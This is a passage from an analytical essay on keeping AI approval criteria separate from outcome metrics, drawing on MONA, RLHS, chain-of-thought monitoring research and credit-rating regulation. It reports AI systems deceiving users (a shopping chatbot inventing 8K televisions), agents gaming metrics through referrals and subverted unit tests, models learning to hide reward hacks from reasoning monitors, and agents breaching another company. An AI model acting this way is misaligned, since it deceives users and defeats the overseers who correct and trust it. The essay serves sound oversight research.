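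According to *PromptOps* (2026), most published work tunes a prompt once against a fixed set of cases. The system it describes repeats the tuning on a growing history of records, with separate rules for when to start, which records to use and which tuning method to apply. In a company that uses such a system, the only decision left to people between rounds is the target, which somebody may have chosen months earlier.

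The results can also be hard to review. In *Multi-Agent LLM Judge* (2025), the automatically tuned prompt was longer and more detailed than the original, with worked examples and directions for adjusting scores in response to feedback. A reviewer might find every sentence of such a prompt sensible and still miss that the prompt as a whole favours referrals.

Tuning often works less well than its designers hope. In the SPLICE experiments, judges performed worse with the best of many sampled prompts than with the hand-written prompt. Sampling also made performance vary far more between judge models than step-by-step revision did (a standard deviation of 0.166, compared with 0.063). *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports six rounds of tuning a code-quality judge, checked against 54 software repositories that experts had labelled. The prompt came to fit the ten cases used for calibration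 instead of expert judgement in general. In the same project, an automatic optimiser raised a measured score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding keywords that a judge favoured.

Overfitting of this kind gives the support company little protection. A judge tuned on ten tickets will mostly learn chance patterns, which may or may not involve referrals. One tuned on 10,000 will learn the real pattern that referred customers seldom reopen their tickets. More data makes the judge better at predicting the metric but, for this purpose, a worse overseer. It is safer to tune the judge on scores from overseers who rated the steps without knowing the results, so that it copies only their foresight, including its mistakes.

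### The case for showing consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that foresight is itself the weak point. When a person rates advice on the spot, the rating depends on what she expects to happen, and the adviser has just influenced those expectations. In simplified form, they compare two ways of valuing an interaction:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

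$U(s)$ is how well the person fares if the true situation is $s$. In the first formula, $b$ is her belief after talking to the system, and a flattering or false answer can shift it. In the second, $P$ comes from a world model, a separate model of what is true and what follows from it. The world model does not receive the system's answer, so even if it makes mistakes, the system gains nothing from misleading the person about them.

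The researchers tested this with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of prices and features for three products, while the customer had to ask. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made the purchase and compared pairs of interactions. It gave feedback either immediately or after learning a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought met its requirement. Training used 10,000 comparisons per task. The researchers scored true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

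With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With simulated hindsight, both measures rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from one of the two chatbots.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | True utility | Share who regretted the purchase |
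|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally well until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can reward deception, although the training feedback came from a model and the human shoppers chose from prepared questions. The effect on sycophancy in the narrow sense was much smaller. On a standard test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight scored 0.667.

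Farquhar and colleagues reply in the MONA paper that this work addresses sycophancy, a single-step hack, while they are concerned with how hindsight affects multi-step hacks. They point to their loan experiment, in which approval based on completed episodes brought discrimination back. For future systems that outperform people, they consider it safer to keep foresight feedback and address single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they could not easily check alone).

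The shopping task offered few opportunities for multi-step hacks because the chatbot took no further action after the customer decided. The simulated outcome was also exactly what the customer cared about. A support company would find this hard to reproduce. If it built its world model from ticket records, the simulation would show a referred customer never coming back, and overseers would approve of the referral. The developers could make the simulation show that customer complaining in the chat only if they already knew about the problem.

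Support agents can commit both kinds of hack. An agent that falsely assures a customer that a fix will work deceives an overseer in one step, just as the chatbot deceived its shoppers. Overseers can catch this without hindsight about the ticket by trying the fix on a test machine. This check removes the agent's influence over their beliefs, which was the aim of Liang and colleagues' method, and it doesn't reward a referral just because the following week is quiet.

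### How managers assess the overseers

Overseers who see no results can still have a reason to favour what raises the metric. If the company pays them a bonus when the agent reaches 75%, an overseer who understands why referrals raise the metric has a reason to approve them.

Managers still have to assess overseers, and an experiment with human forecasters suggests that judging people only on their process has a drawback. The experiment ran in 2014 and 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over ten months, 1,850 participants could estimate the probabilities of up to 137 events, such as a North Korean missile test before a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. All three groups received the same training in good forecasting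 practice.

Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful a participant's written reasons were. The other half came from four kinds of activity, including how often participants updated their forecasts and how many links they cited. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. It ranges from 0 (best) to 2.

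| Participants answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The accuracy group forecast better than the process group by 0.23 standard deviations, and the gap grew over the season. The gap was smaller among individual forecasters, and those judged on both accuracy and process did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone. The process group wrote the most persuasive comments, but readers who changed a forecast because of one gained no more accuracy than they did from other groups' comments. If managers judge overseers only by their explanations, the overseers might similarly become better at explaining than at predicting.

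The researchers scored four activities that had predicted accuracy in the previous three seasons, so the activity half of the process score was fitted to outcomes. A forecaster can add links without thinking any harder, and the researchers did not tell participants the exact formula. Across all groups, people who reported following the guidelines made more accurate forecasts, yet the group with the most reason to follow them was the least accurate. One possible explanation is that the activities became less reliable signs of good work once they earned points. The researchers say that different guidelines or more detailed feedback might have closed the gap.

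The result applies only partly to overseers. Forecasters couldn't influence whether North Korea tested a missile, and the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Overseers do influence what the agent does, and the company's metric counts an abandoned customer as a success, so overseers held accountable for that metric can look better without judging any better. The tournament also gave clear feedback, with one result for each question, whereas a ticket has one result for many steps. The experiment compared groups accountable for different things, but all of them learned how their questions turned out, so it doesn't show how much foresight overseers lose when they never see results.

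The forecasting evidence supports testing overseers' predictions against something other than the metric. The company could ask overseers how likely a proposed fix is to work, run the fix on a test machine and give each overseer a Brier score. They would get the clear feedback that helped the forecasters, and a bonus for accuracy would give them no reason to favor referrals. However, the test covers only steps whose results a machine can check, so it leaves out referrals.

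## Judge whether the separation will survive commercial pressure

After each round of training, the support company gets a new figure for reopened tickets, and its managers will ask what the developers have done about it. A rule that keeps this figure out of the step scores will last only if the developers keep following it each time they are asked.

The argument that the separation won't survive has four premises: results contain information about what customers pay for; developers who tune a system to a measured result almost always raise that result; a rival that does this looks stronger; and the harm comes late or shows up where nobody is measuring. If all four are true, a developer that keeps the separation loses business for a benefit it can't demonstrate, until it drops the rule or a competitor replaces it.

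### Testing the argument

Contract theory gives a precise reason why results are hard to ignore. In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed a manager who pays a worker but cannot observe the worker's effort. He proved that an extra signal improves the best possible contract whenever it carries information about effort that the manager's other signals lack. Economists call this the informativeness principle. For the support company, let $A$ be the approval score, $m$ the ticket's later result and $a$ the quality of the agent's work. On this principle the company loses nothing by ignoring $m$ only if the joint probability of the two signals splits into

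$$f(A, m; a) = g(A, m)\, h(A; a)$$

where $g$ does not depend on $a$. Once the company knows the approval score, the result then adds nothing about quality. This will rarely hold, because overseers make mistakes and some good fixes look odd in advance.

But Holmström's manager knows how effort affects every signal, and the worker can only work more or less hard. The support agent can raise the metric by about 0.9 points either by solving one more problem per hundred tickets or by making four more referrals. The metric is still informative, but a developer who doesn't know about the referrals will misread it. The principle also doesn't require the company to put the information into step scores. The company can use the metric to decide whether to investigate, or whether to sell the product at all. Holmström's result shows that ignoring information has a drawback, which may still be worth accepting.

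Tuning raises metrics. Ought wrote that end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system together to improve the final result, could almost always do better, "at least according to any one metric". That qualification matters because in the MONA coding experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning earned a higher measured reward but did worse on the held-out tests. Retuning by hand also optimises less strongly than end-to-end training, and a gain of a point or two may be chance. The metric may not move over two or three rounds, but it probably will over many rounds with thousands of tickets.

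Suppose three competing suppliers sell support agents and advertise the share of tickets that customers do not reopen. The first has added the referral line, which raises referrals to 70%. The second keeps the separation and has made only the repair that has the agent ask for the software version first. The third has made both changes. If referrals have the same effect as in the earlier figures, the suppliers compare as follows.

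| | Referral line only | Repair only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets not reopened | 74% | 66% | 77% |
| Problems solved | 58% | 63% | 63% |

The supplier that keeps the separation ranks last on the advertised figure, although it solves 63% of problems and the supplier with only the referral line solves 58%. A buyer could discover this by phoning customers, but would need to reach about 760 from each supplier for the gap to equal two standard errors. No number of calls about solved problems would let the buyer tell the supplier that made only the repair from the one that did both, because both solve 63%.

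Complaints to the chat service would distinguish the two suppliers. Per thousand tickets, the supplier that did both leaves about 142 customers with unsolved problems who never reopen the ticket, compared with 34 for the supplier that made only the repair. In the example, all of these customers complain in the chat. A buyer who also pays the chat staff will notice more than 100 extra complaints, perhaps within weeks. If another department pays the staff, or if the customers give up, the harm may stay hidden for years.

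A long delay makes the harm easy to discount. Suppose the referral line earns the supplier an extra $20,000 a month, and the supplier will lose $1 million if buyers discover the practice after two years. By then it has earned $480,000, so the line is profitable on average unless the chance of discovery exceeds 48%. If half the loss falls on buyers and their customers instead, that threshold rises to 96%. A manager who expects to change jobs within two years has even less reason to object.

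The argument is therefore strongest where buyers compare suppliers by one easily measured figure and somebody else bears the harm, and much weaker where buyers see the full consequences of their choice.

### How large is the performance cost?

The performance loss is the task success a developer gives up by keeping the separation. In the table, a supplier that made the repair scores eleven points lower on the metric because it refuses the referral line, but it solves just as many problems. Sceptics of process-based supervision also expect a real loss. One sceptic, an alignment researcher, gives three reasons, all of which arise because the agent chooses each step only by how it will look to an overseer who has not done the work herself.

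Overseers often lack the context to judge an agent's steps. An agent that has spent weeks designing an aircraft may propose emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its steel. The question could be excellent, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell. She could confirm its value after a long explanation, but her scores also have to guide the agent to this question among a thousand or a million similar ones that would achieve nothing, because the agent has no interest of its own in finishing the aircraft. She may have to redo much of the project to score the step properly.

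Exploratory steps are at a disadvantage for a related reason, since their value lies in what the agent will learn from them. A support agent might ask a customer to start the program with every add-on switched off. Overseers will recognise this as ordinary diagnosis and approve it, but they are less likely to approve an unfamiliar experiment whose point depends on a suspicion the agent has built up over twenty messages.

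The agent also loses moves that work for reasons no human understands, such as AlphaGo's move 37. A thorough review with help from other AI systems would reduce this loss, but the sceptic doubts the review would eliminate it.

The same critic thought the separation might not hold back the AI systems of the time, which were not very good at working things out, and might even help them. He expected it to hold AI back severely as AI approaches the ability to transform the economy. If he is right, the pressure to abandon the separation grows as agents become more capable, and so does the danger of hacks that overseers can't recognise.

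A developer can recover some of the lost performance by spending more on oversight, for example by having an overseer read the aircraft agent's notes for an hour. But this takes far more labor than the metric, which the ticket system produces for almost nothing. If a company scores 10,000 steps per round, oversight takes about 330 hours at two minutes per step and about 3,300 hours at twenty minutes per step.

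On some tasks, developers have no results to train on. Ought's examples include forecasts over years or decades (such as the long-term effects of vaccines), public policy, personal planning and research on AI alignment. A developer who trains a new agent every month can't wait ten years to learn whether a forecast was right, so approval in advance may be the best signal available. Even on these tasks, developers can usually measure something early. Clients can rate advice on the day they receive it, and a developer under pressure may retune approval criteria toward those ratings. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings were nearly the same for the chatbot that deceived its customers and the one that didn't.

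When an agent can game the results, the metric overstates how much real performance a developer loses by keeping the separation. The easier the metric is to game, the more a developer can raise it by retuning the approval criteria, and the less that gain is worth. Keeping the separation then sacrifices little or no real performance, but the loss looks largest to anyone who reads only the metric. The real loss is largest on tasks where results arrive quickly and closely match what customers want, which are also the tasks where the separation does the least good.

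### Two attractors

Ought described outcome-based and process-based development as two attractors, meaning that developers who build their systems around either one find it hard to switch. It thought outcome-based development was much harder to leave. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end training replaced structured systems whose parts had clear roles. Ought also observed in 2022 that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on measured outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers tended to prefer outcome-based methods even where those worked worse.

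Ought's case for a process attractor depends on systems protecting themselves through the check described earlier, in which one component rejects another's proposal to tune for a metric. Ought conceded that this works more narrowly than the pull toward outcomes, because it applies only to individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp line between components with a clear role and those without one. Approval rubrics often lack such a line, since a change that repairs a rubric and a change that fits it to task success can have the same wording.

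A commenter on Ought's post accepted that such a check would work, but asked why the people who maintain the system would add it, since in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for the outcome metric. The objection applies to the support company, where the same managers set the 75% target and decide whether the separation stays.

Another commenter replied that maintainers do have a reason of their own, because a system that they tuned to an outcome without understanding how it works may fail when conditions change. This is a commercial risk. For example, if the support company's buyer closes its chat service, reopened tickets will rise for an agent that relies on referrals. But the metric won't show this weakness until then, so the reason persuades only managers who already think about such failures.

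The first commenter thought process-based systems could win for an economic reason instead. A company that builds a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, or it could combine a general vision network with a general action network that represents objects the same way. At least while training costs more than running the system, the modular version is likely to be much cheaper, because many products share the cost of training each network. To stay useful to all its users, a shared module has to keep a meaning that doesn't depend on any one user's metric.

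The same could happen with overseers. If one firm maintained a judge model that scored steps for 200 support companies, it couldn't easily refit the model to one customer's reopened tickets without making it worse for the other 199. However, each customer could still retune the judge for its own use by changing the instructions it gives it, which takes almost no effort. The commenter saw a similar gap in his own proposal and wasn't sure whether a general model that a company had fine-tuned for its own purposes should count as process-based or outcome-based.

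Ought thought that if most systems were largely process-based when AI began to transform the world, small amounts of outcome-based optimisation would probably do little harm. It also predicted that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would see the advantage of supervising process and, if the methods were ready, switch to it for the most important uses. By 2026 there was a record to test these predictions against.

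### The shift to checkable answers

In 2023, it seemed that process supervision might win on performance alone. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two reward models for mathematics, one trained on feedback about each step of a solution and the other on feedback about the final result. A language model produced many solutions to each problem in a standard test set, and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct answer more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions.

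OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by choosing a safer method, and OpenAI acknowledged that pressure to deploy the most capable model can keep developers from accepting that loss. If the safer method also performed better, developers would have a commercial reason to use it. But OpenAI did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. The comparison was also between two judges of finished solutions, in a field where a person can check each line, rather than between agents trained for a long time on either kind of reward.

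Around the same time, OpenAI was working on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first results that gave the company confidence in scaling up this training to mid-2023. He doesn't specify what the training rewarded. At the end of that year, *Math-Shepherd* introduced a way to derive even the scores for individual reasoning steps from final answers.

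The Chinese company DeepSeek was explicit about the move to outcomes in January 2025, when it reported that it had trained its reasoning model R1 largely with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. It had also tried using a model to score intermediate steps, but gave up partly because steps were hard to define and judge and partly because the scoring model encouraged reward hacking. The MONA researchers instead distrust the measured result. Both concerns are reasonable, but DeepSeek had the better case in mathematics, because an answer key is hard to game.

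Rubrics like those for Kimi K2 have since brought human-style judgement back into training for work that no program can check, but in the studies of rubric hacking from 2026, the judges score finished answers rather than estimating in advance how useful each step will be. The largest developers do not publish the full make-up of their rewards, so outsiders must partly guess how their training balances checkable results and judgement.

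OpenAI's response to the events of 2026 gives some indication of whether the separation will survive. In July its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the kind of trouble Ought had in mind. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power use, are evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable.

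The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the accompanying guidelines include cleaning up training data, avoiding rewards for hacks, and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. They also call for stronger containment and live monitoring. In the MONA researchers' terms, the changes to the reward are patches. OpenAI is trying to make measured success harder to fake, but the reported measures do not replace it with approval in advance. The switch to process-based methods that Ought predicted has not followed, at least in this case. Ought said people would switch only if those methods were ready, and for agents that work on long tasks they may not have been.

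### Keeping reasoning away from graders

The rule in current use that is closest to the separation concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. By convention, developers let graders score a model's behaviour but don't show them its chain of thought. Under both rules, developers deliberately leave available information out of the reward.

They do so because a model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an OpenAI experiment in which this happened. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks with a monitor that looked for reward hacks in its reasoning, and the model learned to hack without making it obvious there.

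Developers benefit directly from leaving an agent's reasoning out of grading. In an OpenAI experiment with coding environments, the agent discovered two hacks during training that affected nearly all the environments. A monitor with access to the agent's reasoning was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the unit tests. OpenAI later found that monitoring only actions and final outputs performed far worse than monitoring the chain of thought. A developer that grades the reasoning therefore damages a tool it relies on. Developers also give up little by leaving the reasoning out, because they can still reward results in full.

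If developers can keep any rule of this kind, they should be able to keep this one. Anthropic nevertheless broke it several times by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the company's own disclosures:

| Anthropic model | What reached the training signal | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Chains of thought | Apparently, unclear priorities about whether to avoid this |
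| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training | A technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of training episodes | A separate technical error, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Any of these errors could have happened without commercial pressure. Redwood Research speculates that many groups built training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It also points out that protecting chains of thought was not a top priority for Anthropic because its safety claims did not rely much on them.

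A company with many urgent tasks can fail to follow an easy rule without ever deciding to break it. The separation is more exposed to this kind of neglect than a rule about whether graders see the chain of thought. An engineer can check whether a grader receives a chain of thought by looking at the text a program passes to it. It is harder to establish whether a developer rewrote a criterion because of last month's figures, since that depends partly on her memory and motives, and she may not be sure of them herself.

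Redwood Research also suspects that training shapes the chains of thought of Anthropic's models even when no grader sees them. A model does not strongly distinguish its reasoning from its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer, so rewarding answers probably changes how it reasons. One Redwood researcher guesses that this matters more than the accidents. Similarly, in retuning, the rule can hold within every round while information gets in by a route it doesn't cover.

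Researchers also disagree about whether the convention is right. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, who points out that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's behaviour but forbid it for its internal workings, and thinks the answer depends on facts nobody has established yet. The essay tentatively favours using more such measures in training while reserving some for evaluation. It warns that training on them also partly rewards misbehaviour they fail to detect. A laboratory could relax the convention because it found these arguments convincing, without any commercial motive.

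OpenAI has endorsed the separation for now. The Indian Express reports that the company's September guidelines recommend that automated graders should not have access to a model's reasoning, although the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not deployment. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines are closer to a statement of intent than a binding commitment.

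### Commercial costs that developers accepted

Some decisions in 2026 show that a developer will slow down for safety. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI then built new evaluations, added monitoring and restored limited access. The blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though doing so slowed its own progress.

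In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stricter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

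These substantial sacrifices count against the view that a commercial developer will always choose speed. But OpenAI acted after visible failures, including an attack on another company, and it could end each pause once it had better safeguards. A developer that keeps the separation has to make a sacrifice in every round, usually without an incident to point to, and can't show which hacks it has avoided. Most of the evidence for OpenAI's restraint also comes from OpenAI, which had a strong interest in looking careful by then. California has sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. So far, no court finding supports that allegation.

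One decision that went the other way was the GPT-4o update of 2025, when OpenAI let a popular user trial outweigh its testers' doubts. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, matching a pledge by Anthropic. The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November were narrower, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They cover short pilot projects without access to the company's internal messaging, and none of the projects tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He considers the agreements valuable but short of the promise. Within a few months of the incident, OpenAI was already negotiating how much outside evaluation to accept.

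OpenAI's guidelines do address one weakness in managers' incentives. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says the guidelines recommend that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, each with the power to veto it. The performance reviews of those in charge of the run should also cover the safety case and any incident. This would give the people who make the decision some personal stake in harm that appears later. A manager who has to explain an incident has a reason to ask whether a run is safe, but less reason to ask why someone gave referrals two more points, since a few diverted complaints will never become an incident.

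### The outlook for the separation

No developer is publicly known to train the agents it deploys with MONA. There is therefore no known example of a company keeping the separation for years or abandoning it after adopting it, and all the evidence about whether it will survive is indirect. The lack of known adopters is only weak evidence that companies resist the method for commercial reasons, because the MONA researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

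The indirect evidence suggests the separation will probably not last if it depends only on the good intentions of a team with a metric to meet. Developers have moved toward checkable results wherever they could get them, and one of the most safety-minded companies repeatedly failed to keep a rule that was clearer and easier to follow. The pauses of 2026 show that a developer will delay its work for safety when the danger is visible and outsiders are watching. Retuning usually meets neither condition, because each change is small and looks like ordinary product work.

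The separation is more likely to survive on tasks where results arrive too late to use, and where a failure would cost the developer more than a better metric could earn. It is also more likely to survive if the buyer measures what it wants. If the support company's customers counted chat complaints along with reopened tickets, the referral line would no longer win contracts, and the company's developers would have much less reason to add it.

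## Write rules for changing approval criteria

Developers tend to abandon good intentions when a metric is disappointing, so a developer that wants to keep approval criteria separate from task success needs rules about who may change what, and when. The rules have to cover the rubric, the choice of checkpoint and the overseers' instructions. If the support company's rules cover only the rubric, its developers can put the referral line in the guidance notes instead.

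Credit-rating agencies are a precedent. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. The agencies therefore have to keep their own commercial results out of their criteria, much as the support company has to keep ticket results out of its rubric. Standard & Poor's (S&P) had a written rule requiring this before the 2008 financial crisis, but business concerns affected its criteria anyway.

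### How business results reached S&P's criteria

In September 2004, S&P published a code of practice under which a borrower's fee could not be a factor in the analysis. S&P later reported that it had begun that year to separate its commercial and analytical work more formally. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which S&P agreed to in 2015, describes what happened in the meantime to CDO Evaluator, the model S&P used to rate collateralised debt obligations, which are bonds backed by pools of other debts.

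The head of the group that rated these bonds helped direct an update of the model in 2004. He wanted it to have little effect on one line of business and to raise ratings by two or three notches in another, where S&P hoped to gain market share. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he believed S&P would lose business over them. In July 2005, S&P told investment banks about a later version before releasing it. One bank replied that the existing model gave certain pools of low-rated debt better ratings than S&P's two main rivals did, and that S&P would lose this advantage with the new version. On July 20, a managing director reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release.

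Managers used commercial results to decide which rating criteria to test, resist or delay. Analysts could then apply the surviving criteria in good faith, and nobody had to alter the rating of any particular bond. Retuning works the same way, because overseers can score every step honestly under a rubric that somebody else has fitted to the task-success metric.

S&P's business also affected decisions not to act. In February 2007, the staff who monitored mortgage bonds recommended public warnings on parts of about 30 deals. A committee that included people who rated new deals issued warnings on 11. One managing director said he was told at the time that an executive outside the analytical function had decided to make downgrades only gradually. That July, S&P placed 612 classes of these bonds under review at once. A developer's rules therefore also have to cover refusals and delays in changing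 the criteria. If overseers propose deducting credit for pointless referrals and a manager postpones the proposal until the quarter ends, task success has influenced the rubric even though nobody changed it.

S&P and its parent company agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In *Remarks* at the announcement, Acting Associate Attorney General Delery recalled the government's allegation that S&P had "limited, adjusted and delayed" updates to its criteria to protect market share and profits. PBS reported that S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing, but the Justice Department treats the agreed facts as an admission that business concerns affected decisions about S&P's models. Those facts show that commercial results influenced the testing and timing of updates, but not how the criteria would have differed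 without that influence.

### The rules that followed

The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted new rules for rating agencies in August 2014. An agency may not issue a rating if anyone who helps to determine it, or who develops or approves the method behind it, also takes part in sales or marketing. The draft rule contained only this ban. Commenters objected that managers could still judge analysts by market share or delay a new model to protect that share, so the final rule also covers analysts who are "influenced by sales or marketing considerations". Depending on the circumstances, an agency can breach the rule if a sales manager pressures analysts, even if the analysts resist.

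*Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains further rules for changing methods. Most have a natural equivalent in approval-based training.

| Rule for rating agencies | Equivalent for approval criteria |
|---|---|
| The board approves rating methods | Someone senior, outside the product team, approves the rubric |
| The agency publishes each material change, the reason for it and the likelihood that current ratings will change | Developers record each change, the reason for it and which recorded steps would score differently |
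| The agency discloses which version of a method it used for a rating | Each approval score carries the version of the rubric, guidance and judge behind it |
| The agency applies a changed method to every rating that the method covers | Overseers apply a new criterion to every kind of step it describes |
| If a conflict of interest influenced a rating, the agency revises or reaffirms it, or places it under review within 15 days | If outcome information influenced a criterion, developers review the agents they trained with it |

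The agencies must also consider, though not necessarily adopt, a long list of controls, including review by people who did not write the method.

The comparison is limited because the agencies' rules exclude only commercial results and allow other outcome information, such as how rated bonds later performed. This makes sense for bonds, because a rating usually has little influence on whether the borrower defaults. But the support agent can influence whether a customer reopens a ticket, and the company uses the figure for reopened tickets both to sell its product and to judge the quality of its work. The company can't allow that figure as evidence of quality while excluding it as a commercial result, so it needs a stricter rule than the agencies do.

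There is little evidence on whether the SEC's rules worked. In Treasury & Risk's *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules* (2014), a commissioner said examiners were still finding agencies that did not follow their own procedures, but he was describing the years before the new rules. Another commissioner voted against the rules and called part of the text "an impossible standard for compliance". The law firm King & Spalding describes a later SEC order against the rating agency Morningstar for breaking the ban on combining analytical work with sales. Morningstar paid a penalty and agreed to strengthen its controls.

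That order shows that an agency broke the rule and that the regulator could detect and punish the breach. The breach concerned the part of the rule about who does which job, which is easier to establish than whether an analyst considered market share. None of this evidence measures whether ratings became more accurate.

### A change procedure

The support company could adopt six rules, each of which closes one route for outcome information and leaves others open.

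Before the results of a new round come in, anyone who wants to change the approval criteria writes down how the change would help the customer, which earlier results she has seen, and what else should be true if she is right. This prevents developers from inventing a reason after the metric has gone up. The rule takes an hour or two per change, and the company gives up improvements nobody can explain. Developers can still get around it by writing ten well-argued proposals and keeping the three that raise the metric most. That choice can carry almost seven bits of information about the outcomes. The company therefore has to accept or reject each proposal before measuring its effect, and require a new written reason for any reversal.

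A versioned log holds every rubric, guidance note, set of worked examples and judge prompt. It also lists the checkpoints that developers compared and their rule for choosing among them, which they must enter before they see the scores. Without a log, a developer can change one sentence of guidance and nobody will later be able to explain why referrals began to score higher. Keeping records is cheap. The SEC estimated that retaining records of internal controls would cost the whole rating industry about $12,000 initially and $3,000 a year after that. But a log can be incomplete, because people may settle a question in conversation and record only the decision, or leave out proposals they refused or postponed. For example, a list of adopted changes would have omitted S&P's delay.

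The company also divides its staff into a results team, which sees what happened to tickets, and a rubric team, which writes the criteria and the guidance without seeing that information. The rubric team therefore can't fit a criterion to the table of success rates by type of step. It still needs to learn from failures, so the results team gives it a random sample of tickets with the endings removed. The sample is random because choosing only reopened tickets would reveal the outcome.

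Any manager who talks to both teams can undo this arrangement. If the rubric has 32 criteria and she suggests that the team look again at the one on referrals, she has passed on up to five bits of information in a harmless-sounding remark. The SEC's staff found a similar problem at the three largest rating agencies, where employees responsible for winning business told those who developed criteria about their commercial concerns. Separate teams are also expensive for a small company, which is why US law required the SEC to provide exceptions for small rating agencies. A developer with four employees could instead hire an outside reviewer to maintain the rubric.

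Someone whose pay does not depend on task success signs off on each change. This removes the most direct motive for accepting a weak reason, such as a bonus for reaching 75%. The company has to pay someone who knows support work well enough to judge the reasons, and changes wait until she has read them. She is still not fully independent, because she probably owns shares, wants promotion and reports to someone with a sales target. A manager can also replace her with somebody more agreeable or send her more proposals than she can read. Commenters on the SEC's draft wanted to bar managers from punishing analysts when clients complained, and the approver needs the same protection. The company could also copy the SEC's position on pressure and treat any request that she consider the metric as a breach, even if she refuses.

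#### A cap on outcome-driven changes

Some changes will depend on results despite these rules, because a company may be unwilling to give up every improvement it can't explain. A cap limits how many it makes. A count of changes is easy to evade, since developers can bundle 20 edits into one, so it is better to count the alternatives. If they prepared $n_j$ alternatives before the $j$-th choice and used results to pick one, they have spent

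$$B = \sum_j \log_2 n_j$$

bits, and by the earlier argument about checkpoints no behaviour can become more than $2^B$ times as likely. With an allowance of six bits a year, the company could choose twice among eight checkpoints, or once among eight checkpoints and once among eight rubrics. Either way, a behaviour's probability could rise by a factor of at most 64.

As with checkpoints, the cap gives strong protection against very rare hacks but none against common ones. The calculation also assumes that developers wrote the alternatives before seeing the results, because a criterion written afterwards can carry much more information than a choice from a list. Developers can evade the cap by labelling a fit as a repair, or by testing 50 variants privately and reporting two. They may also feel entitled to use their whole allowance.

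Limiting the size of each change instead would protect the company less consistently. In the simplified Camera Dropbox example, capping the weight of measured results at 10% would have stopped the hack when overseers saw no value in blocking the camera, but not when they thought blocking it was almost as good as an honest push.

#### Urgent repairs

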